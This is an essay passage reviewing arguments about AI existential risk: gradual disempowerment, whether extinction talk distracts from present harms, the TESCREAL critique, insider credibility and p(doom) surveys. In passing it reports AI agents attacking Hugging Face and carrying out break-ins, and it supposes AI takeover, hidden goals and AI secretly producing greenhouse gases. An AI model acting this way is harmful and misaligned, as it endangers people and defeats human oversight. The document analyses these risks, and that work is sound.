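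Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation, so a local failure can quickly become a global one. She points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a crisis can spread, but the accumulative hypothesis also requires that nobody can repair the damage. The world did recover from the pandemic, and the same connections that spread the virus helped scientists share its genetic sequence and companies distribute vaccines. Interdependence could make recovery harder if every country failed at once, but she does not explain why recovery would then be impossible rather than slow.

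This objection is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which may not involve a collapse that people could rebuild from. Kulveit and colleagues argue that bad regimes and destructive ideologies failed partly because they still depended on workers who could strike, taxpayers who could refuse to pay, and soldiers who could refuse to shoot. An institution run by machines would be free of those limits, so past recoveries may be a poor guide to whether people could regain control of it.

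Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories make people too passive because they include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out reactions that would slow it down. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Workers at risk from AI are often highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise. Countries also differ, so the European Union might protect jobs that American companies would automate, and the Chinese government might restrict AI to keep its own power. If people lost control in only some countries, that would not yet be the global and permanent loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

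Jedlička thinks society may change abruptly before any great breakthrough in AI, because people expect one. He calls this a "social singularity". The fear of losing control could make people restrict AI and so prevent the outcome they feared. Or the fear could lead to violent conflict between those who depend on AI and those displaced by it.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her scenario includes protests, riots and temporary recoveries, and in her account of surveillance, resistance makes the government stricter. He is right that neither theory says much about resistance that succeeds. But the Luddites lost, and the government used thousands of soldiers to suppress them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-run security forces could make the next revolt easier to crush. Jedlička also warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves just because the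 surviving ones did.

### How strong is the chain of causes?

Critics can also accept that such a disaster is possible but still ask why anyone should expect it. Carlsmith gave a probability for each step of his argument, so readers can see which step to dispute, but Kasirzadeh gives no probabilities. She does not say how much inequality or mistrust would bring a society to the threshold, and she leaves computer simulations of the process to future research.

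She answers that her model's complexity is an advantage, because real societies are complex and researchers could monitor them for early warnings. That is a good reason to study how harms interact. But a theory in which almost any harm can contribute to almost any collapse is very hard to test, and monitoring is of limited use until someone knows how much damage is dangerous. She also writes that there is "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, which may be true but is not evidence that either is likely.

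Kulveit and colleagues propose a clearer mechanism, but its central claim is also hard to test because no large society has ever been able to do without human labour. The nearest comparison may be *rentier states*, which get most of their income from oil or other resources instead of from taxing citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty" because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

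This is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are both high-income countries where citizens receive generous public services. Their governments share much of their oil wealth but give citizens little say in how they rule, which resembles relative disempowerment more than destitution. Norway also has great oil wealth but remains a healthy democracy, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found the oil. A state that does not need its citizens' labour may neglect them, keep them comfortable, or continue to obey them, and its earlier institutions seem to affect which of these it does.

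Pensioners are also hard for the theory to explain. They do little paid work, yet democracies treat them well because they vote, so voting might be enough to protect everyone even if nobody worked. A defender of the theory could answer that today's pensioners live in states that still depend on their children's labour, and that elections survive partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to help cancel them. If machines replaced those soldiers and officials, elections would be easier to cancel. No existing country provides a test that could settle which side is right.

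### Is it still "existential"?

Accumulated harms can be existential, because humanity loses just as much if it loses its future over a century as it would in a day. Bostrom counted slow "whimpers" as existential from the start, contrary to how Kasirzadeh presents the older literature. Some people think that calling any of this existential stretches the word too far. Ord, for example, used "catastrophe" for a single decisive event "rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum", so he would exclude an accumulation of harms by definition.

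According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment of this kind requires that people lose real influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on machines is not enough, because people often delegate decisions and keep the power to change the rules. For example, a city may let software control its traffic lights while its council can still replace the software.

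A harm that only makes such a loss more likely is better described as a risk factor, which is how Ord described mass unemployment. Distrust of elections could be another. If every contributing harm counted as existential, the word would cover almost everything that goes wrong with AI and would no longer help people compare risks. Kasirzadeh partly agrees, since she says that not all social risks have existential implications.

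### How far the two concerns overlap

Kasirzadeh concludes that social and existential risks should not be treated as separate. This is right about harms that reduce people's ability to correct later mistakes. Concentrated power is the best example. It is unfair now, it could let a company or government ignore public objections to dangerous systems, and it could speed up gradual disempowerment. People who think superintelligence is a fantasy and people who expect it within five years both have reason to want strong courts, free elections and limits on what one company can control.

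Other societal harms overlap much less with existential risk. A fake nude image can devastate a teenager, and people should prevent it for her sake, even though doing so would hardly change the chance of human extinction. A fairer economy would not reveal whether an AI system was hiding its goals, so researchers would still need to examine the system itself.

People still have to choose how to divide money and attention between the two dangers, and critics say talk of extinction already distorts that choice. Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social harms accumulate as to how a superintelligence might fail. Her argument justifies giving accumulating harms more attention than they have received, but an equal share would require some evidence that the two dangers are about equally likely or equally easy to reduce. A smaller first step would be to find out which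 present harms weaken a society's ability to recover. Researchers could compare how places with different levels of trust, inequality and dependence on automated systems cope with the same blackout or cyberattack.

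## Does talk of extinction serve the industry and push present harms aside?

Critics of the extinction warnings often argue both that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing and that they come from self-interest or ideology. Either could be true without the other. For example, people who sincerely fear extinction might still crowd out other concerns by warning about it.

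### The distraction argument

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, sets countries racing against one another, weakens the case for regulation and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion. That month Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, told a human-rights conference that the fear of extinction was a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Meredith Whittaker of Signal criticised Hinton for treating harms that already affect women, Black people and workers in insecure jobs as less than existential.

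Swoboda and colleagues turned this complaint into a formal argument. Its premises are that extinction talk has the four effects in the table and that, if it does, it distracts from real harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

| Claimed effect of extinction talk | Answer from Swoboda and colleagues |
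|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | They are prominent because they already had money and power, and many other people signed the 2023 Statement |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands |
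| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise |

They add that attention is not a fixed quantity, so even these effects might not amount to distraction. They concede some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean up training data, which someone worried about a takeover may think a waste of effort. They find the distraction argument largely unsupported.

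Their evidence doesn't fully support that verdict. To show that companies attend to present harms, they note that Google's chief executive called biased pictures from one of its image generators unacceptable and took the feature offline. But a company can apologise for a scandal and still prefer lawmakers to discuss the distant future. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators. The complaint suggests that OpenAI suppressed warnings, but it doesn't show which risks the company wanted the public to discuss. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. This doesn't make the paper wrong, but anyone who discounts executives' claims because of their interests should discount the paper's claims for the same reason.

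The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answered the *Nature* editorial more directly by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk. The same regulators will have to handle both, and decisions made now may limit what people can do later. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise defended discussing the two together. Price accepts that time and money are limited, though, and the distraction argument is strongest here.

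Some critics now make a milder version of the charge. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that they take long-term risks seriously. But they argue that extreme positions, both hopeful and fearful, make it harder to govern AI well.

### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument with newspaper headlines. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers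 had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on how capable AI was of producing each one, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a change that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

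| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one result supports the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for a few to look true by chance, and after correction for this the drop just missed the usual threshold for significance. It did not reappear in the larger June experiment. In February, the extinction headlines made people *more* inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study as support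 for its view that one worry about AI usually adds to another. The February result fits that view, but the June results are too weak to show it.

In the June experiment, people in every group also considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi emphasise this, but it has little bearing on whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, since they might have worried about those harms even more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

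The study is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. It cannot show the effect of years of coverage. More importantly, participants could give every risk in the table a ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends its only free week on extinction cannot spend the same week on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

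Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigners' messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger with their own lives. People worry more about jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, talk of extinction is unlikely to displace the public's other concerns, but it might still displace those of officials and donors, whom this research did not examine.

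### Laws and budgets

The warnings have reached lawmakers. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the Statement's words about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The Center for AI Safety also helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of the most advanced models and made their developers legally liable. Critics say such bills turn the debate towards speculative threats.

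But the warnings' influence on lawmakers doesn't show that present harms were neglected. Politicians who had heard the warnings still dealt with those harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, partly because it overlooked the risks from smaller, specialised models. He signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in the same period, and a narrower law on advanced models the following year. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a committee of Britain's House of Lords called the fear of extinction exaggerated and said it must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

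The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, which concentrated on the gravest dangers. Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus as normal for an international meeting, and compare it to climate summits that discuss global warming rather than the loss of habitats. The comparison assumes that extinction should be the main subject of a summit on AI. The critics deny this, and it is less widely accepted than the view that warming is the main subject of a climate summit.

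The evidence about funding is weaker still. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that organisations working on AI ethics had kept their funding and that public interest in their subjects had held steady or grown. By contrast, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, points to a single cryptocurrency investor's $665 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. That is an enormous sum for a campaign group, but the donor might never have spent it on work on bias.

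People also mean different things by "distraction". Suppose donors give $100 million a year to work on present harms and $10 million to work on extinction, and five years later they give $120 million and $200 million. Funding for present harms has grown by $20 million, but its share of the total has fallen from 91% to 38%. Grunewald's kind of evidence can show that funding for present harms wasn't cut, but it can't rule out a loss of influence or show how much donors would have given to present harms if nobody had warned of extinction.

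### What a company could gain

Warnings of extinction may serve the AI industry by making its products sound impressive, even though companies do not usually advertise that their products might kill everyone. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, argues that "AI" is largely a sales label for a mixture of technologies. In their view, people who promise wonders and people who predict doom both help to sell AI, because both assume it is very powerful.

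Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries normally play down danger, as tobacco and energy companies did. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because being deadly does not help sell cigarettes, while an AI able to outwit humanity could presumably also do useful work, such as a company's accounts. It is therefore plausible that talk of extinction helps sell AI, though nobody has shown that fear of extinction brought in investment that useful products would not have attracted anyway. Bender and Hanna's case was also easier to make when chatbots were the industry's main product. The break-ins of 2026 were evidence of real ability, and they embarrassed the companies whose agents carried them out.

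Critics also suggest that the warnings help the industry get favourable regulation, but they disagree about how. Some say the warnings keep rules away from existing products by directing lawmakers' attention to machines that do not yet exist. Others say the warnings lead to heavy rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. Either could happen, but a single law cannot do both to the same firm. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked American senators in 2023 to license the most powerful models. When SB 1047 proposed binding duties the next year, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. This suggests that the companies prefer general warnings to specific obligations, and that they do not control what politicians do with the warnings.

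Talk of extinction may also let companies set the agenda. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports academic ethicists' complaint that technology leaders monopolise the global debate. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that the usual language shifts blame from companies to machines. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, news reports said the agents had "gone rogue", but Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, blamed OpenAI's poor security.

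Ball has a good point about language, because a reader who pictures a runaway machine may forget to ask who was responsible for it. But describing what the agents did doesn't have to excuse the company. To explain how the attack succeeded, investigators had to describe how the agents divided up the work.

The academic literature also tends to neglect companies. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology firms. Their search terms included "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which would tend to find papers about machines rather than firms. Still, researchers concerned about dangerous systems have good reason to study the companies most likely to build them.

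*Nature* and Gebru suggested that the people giving the warnings were not being straightforward. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) proposed a test of sincerity: if the industry leaders who signed the Statement thought that their current or next systems might wipe everyone out, they should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Executives can answer that their rivals would carry on without them, so the world is safer if a careful company stays in front. That answer is coherent but very convenient, because staying in front is exactly what a company would do for profit.

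Other facts don't fit the cynical account well. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and many signatories of the Statement were academics with no AI company to promote. Public fear also costs companies money. Incidents did more than warnings to cause California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, but every incident is more expensive when the public is alarmed. Swoboda and colleagues are right that a firm that spread fear to escape regulation would be taking a considerable risk.

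### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute the fear to ideology. In 2023 they coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists, like extropians, look forward to spreading new kinds of mind through space. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky to help people reason better. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority now. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that AI's greatest enthusiasts and its most frightened opponents both emerged from this group of ideologies.

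Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. They claim that transhumanism grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, which tried to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that all seven movements are closely connected with transhumanism, have many members in common, expect either paradise or doom, and share the eugenicists' preoccupation with intelligence. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have put tens of billions of dollars into them, which has helped to make AGI the industry's goal. Gebru and Torres also say that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets a company pose as humanity's protector while it concentrates power and sells unsafe products.

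One of Gebru and Torres's arguments does not depend on the history of eugenics. They argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what traffic it must carry, but there is no complete list of tests for a machine meant to do any task. This is a serious problem and a reason to worry about AGI, so the argument also supports some of the people Gebru and Torres criticise.

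Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the term "TESCREAL" describes the shared background to a conversation rather than a single creed. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays AI will be responsible for the deaths of people it could have saved. The two men share some unusual assumptions, including that the future will soon become very strange, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. But many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and some focus mainly on buying malaria nets.

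Brennan was writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, but the distinction is useful. Bareis and colleagues overlook it when they say that Andreessen's closeness to Vice President JD Vance helped move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen is one of that agenda's fiercest opponents.

Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it with or without a theory about the far future, and someone who finds that absurd will worry more about the climate. This is mostly right, though values still affect how much people would sacrifice to prevent a small risk.

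Torres's own views show that a belief's origin is weak evidence about whether it is true. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres attacks Yudkowsky and Soares for hiding a transhumanist agenda, then agrees with them that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Torres thinks such a machine is a long way off, but wants to ban it permanently.

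Torres objects to what Yudkowsky and Soares hope to build later. Yudkowsky has said that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life, although he does not think people face that choice. Readers of his book against human extinction have good reason to ask what kind of future he wants to protect, but his view does not weaken the argument that a badly made superintelligence would be deadly.

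### Who counts as an expert?

Ball criticizes journalists for treating anyone who builds AI as an authority on the fate of the world, but he does not accuse the people who give these warnings of lying. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a new wave of alarm, and Ball wrote afterward that he thought Coxon was genuinely worried. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction might come about, Coxon pointed to the Hugging Face attack. Ball remarked that he could have come up with that story himself, since it required no inside knowledge.

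Ball sees the same mistake when insiders are optimistic. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, predicts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball says this forecast leaves drug developers staring into the distance. Hinton is also a Nobel laureate, but few cognitive scientists share his suspicion that today's AI is conscious.

Ball developed the argument in an October essay for Prospect. He wrote that the industry has spread a myth of exceptional men building things that nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. Bender told him that insiders are believed uncritically whether they promise paradise or predict disaster, while the media ignore their critics or put them in a "sceptics box". In Ball's view, the industry also defines its own goal, because companies count as "general intelligence" whichever human abilities they can measure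 and sell, and leave out others such as empathy.

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, goes further in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that the futures that technology billionaires talk about, including superintelligence and cities in space, are mostly implausible, and that believing in them lets rich men treat the growth of their businesses as a moral duty. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) calls the book an ideological pamphlet and objects that humanity can have no future, good or bad, unless it manages existential risks. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether superintelligence is such a risk, which Becker doubts.

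Ball is right that someone can know how to train a model without knowing how governments, armies or economies would respond to it. But the claim in his article's subheading that working in the industry makes people *less* reliable is too sweeping. Employees may be the only people who know how an unreleased model behaved in a test, or whether managers followed their own security rules.

People who find the warnings exaggerated can have commercial interests too. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg among those who wanted to focus on current problems instead. At the time he ran global affairs at Meta, which would have had to comply with any new rules on advanced models. Researchers who study present harms also compete for grants with those who study extinction. Disqualifying people for having an interest in the outcome would exclude almost everyone from this debate.

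### How much weight should insiders' words have?

A person's motives matter more when we judge testimony than when we judge an argument. Anyone can inspect Carlsmith's six premises, so his motives hardly matter. If an executive says that an unreleased model frightened him, his motives matter a great deal because readers have to take his word for it.

Price makes a similar allowance in saying that people should ignore attacks on a messenger's character unless the attacks affect the credibility of the advice. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that cold weather could make them fail. NASA officials reacted with open disdain, the company's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board. Price concludes that people who want to go ahead have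 their own reasons to disparage a warning.

The *Challenger* engineers had two advantages as witnesses that many AI insiders lack. They had designed the part whose failure they predicted, as Price acknowledges, and their warning went against their employer's interests. An AI executive who warns of extinction while raising money may be serving the company's interests.

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's new model is dangerous, and then the company's chief executive says it is. If executives would say so 80% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, because the warning makes the product sound powerful, the reader should raise the estimate only to about 13%. Suppose instead that the warning comes from an employee who resigns and loses money by speaking. If such employees speak out 30% of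 the time when the danger is real and 5% of the time when it is not, the estimate should rise from 10% to 40%.

Resigning shows that a person is sincere, but not necessarily that he is right. Someone who joined an AI company because he already expected superintelligence might give the same warning whatever he saw there. If he is 30% likely to give it whether or not the danger is real, his warning should not change the reader's estimate of the danger. This is the strongest remaining point in the TESCREAL thesis. AI laboratories attract people who already believe in the enormous power of AI, and those people work with others who agree, so the same warning from ten of them is weaker evidence than ten independent warnings.

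Insiders are most useful when they describe something specific they saw that outsiders can check. The public learned far more from the records of the Hugging Face attack than from Coxon's posts, and outside researchers could examine the records without deciding whether anyone at OpenAI was a transhumanist.

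## How likely is catastrophe, and what are the estimates worth?

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In a post on X, he warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before any of his shares vested.

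Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. In a later post, which HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduces, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence that came from AI improving itself. Coxon also told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that their colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We're all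 going to die, but not from AI*.

News outlets soon misreported the number. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* gave it as *under* 10%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) changed the date from 2036 to 2030, apparently by merging Hubinger's estimate with Coxon's sentence, which contained no probability.

People call figures like Hubinger's *p(doom)*, but they mean different things by "doom". In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of disaster within a year at "maybe 20%". His full sentence, quoted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), covers being dead or enslaved, but also being unable to live normally because of a war or a released bioweapon. His estimate is higher than Hubinger's and for a much shorter period, but it is also for a much broader event.

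### Marcus's reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, responded two days after Coxon resigned with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts that many people at the laboratories really are afraid, but he thinks that knowing how to build AI gives them no special knowledge of how the rest of the world works.

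Marcus's main objection is to the last step of the argument. Even if superintelligent machines wanted to take over and nobody could unplug them, he says, somebody must still explain how this would lead to the death of every human, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He writes that people who predict extinction are imagining a war between humans and machines, but know nothing about how wars work and underestimate how well people would fight back. He also blames a decade of such warnings for making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

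Marcus's main objection is a good one against forecasts of extinction, and the RAND team's findings support it. It is weaker against forecasts of disempowerment, since an AI could take control without killing everyone. His title refers only to 2030, and he thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually, so he could be right about 2030 while Hubinger was right about 2036. The claim that warnings enriched the companies, even if true, has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

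Marcus said on Fox Business on 5 October that AI would lead to deaths and that companies could not be left to regulate themselves (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

Other sceptics reject a different step. Newport, a computer scientist, replied to the Anthropic employees that nobody knows how to create a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. Evidence that AI was speeding up AI research should worry someone who agrees with Newport, but it would do little to persuade someone who relies on Marcus's main objection.

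### What the surveys found

Surveys can show whether Hubinger's estimate is unusual. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its 2023 survey, Katja Grace and her colleagues wrote to people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% of them replied, or 2,778 people. Different respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction.

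The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting events such as elections and wars. It counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, and defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| People asked | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
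| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
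| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | – |
| Superforecasters | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | – |

The Irish Times attributes the 0.38% and 2.1% to superforecasters and experts together, but the AI experts gave figures about six to eight times as high. The newspaper also cites nine forecasters who in 2023 put the chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. That is a very small group, and its estimate covers an extra century.

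The researchers' mean is far above their median because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%, which almost exactly matches the 2023 survey. Without the person who said 80%, the median would still be 5% but the mean would fall to 9.2%. The median therefore describes a typical researcher's answer, while a few very high answers can raise the mean considerably. A journalist could accurately report either figure as the view of "the average researcher".

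Wording also changes the answers, sometimes illogically. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the probability of catastrophe by that route cannot be higher than the probability by all routes together. Yet the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the broader question. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

In the same survey, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined estimates gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

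In a separate experiment with the public, the Forecasting Research Institute changed people's estimates even more by changing how it asked the question. People who gave a percentage put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at a median of 5%. The median was 1 in 15 million among people who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Someone who answers "5%" may mean only that extinction is unlikely but not impossible.

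Polls of the public have the same problem. In a YouGov poll in mid-2025, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. But in a 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, only 9% of Americans thought this was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. People can be concerned about something they think improbable, so a poll about concern is a poor measure of p(doom).

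Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. A small survey taken at one time cannot show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read the arguments.

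The Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times correctly says that extinction scenarios are "far from an expert consensus", citing the International AI Safety Report among others. But experts don't agree that the danger is negligible either. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Those who declined to answer may have been less worried or may have had less time.

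### What can such a number mean?

If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of several hundred days, it should rain on about a tenth of them. Nobody can check p(doom) this way, because humanity can die out only once and nobody would be alive afterwards to compare the forecast with the outcome. Hubinger's number is a *credence*, a measure of how strongly he believes something. If he had said exactly 10%, he would have meant that he found extinction within a decade about as credible as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten.

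Some critics think such figures are worse than useless. Vermeer, who led the RAND study, told the Los Angeles Times (*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026) that people present them as quantitative forecasts, but they are "better understood as prophecies" because each depends on assumptions nobody can test. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* objects that nobody has a framework for assigning these probabilities. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks the superforecasters are probably closest to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

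These critics are right that "10%" sounds more precise than it is. But people who refuse to give a number still have to judge how likely extinction is. A government that does nothing about the risk acts as if it were too small to matter, with no more data than Hubinger has. Giving a number at least lets others see when someone's beliefs conflict, as the researchers' answers about loss of control did.

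The Breakthrough Journal essay recommends examining the path to each disaster instead of the headline figure. The RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few warheads exist, but left open extinction by global heating because an AI might secretly manufacture huge amounts of very strong greenhouse gases. The essay asks why an AI that could take over that much industry could not also build more warheads. The question is fair, and it shows how much any estimate depends on the powers people assume an AI will have.

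The surveys are therefore decent evidence that many people who know the technology take the danger seriously, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a 1% chance from a 10% chance.

### From "could" to "probably"

Goertzel and Agar complained that writers describe a possible disaster and then treat it as probable. Readers could easily make the same mistake with Coxon's phrase "could kill us all" and with the RAND team's finding that it could not rule out certain routes to extinction.

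Being unable to rule out a catastrophe doesn't justify giving it a probability as high as 10%. There might be 20 unrelated disasters that nobody can rule out, such as a runaway virus from a laboratory or an unknown effect of a new chemical. If we gave each a 10% chance this century, the chance of at least one would be 88%, compared with 2% if we gave each a 0.1% chance. Nobody can rule out any of the 20 in either case, so we can't use that fact to choose between the figures. To justify 10%, a forecaster needs some positive reason to expect the disaster, such as evidence that training regularly gives AI systems dangerous goals.

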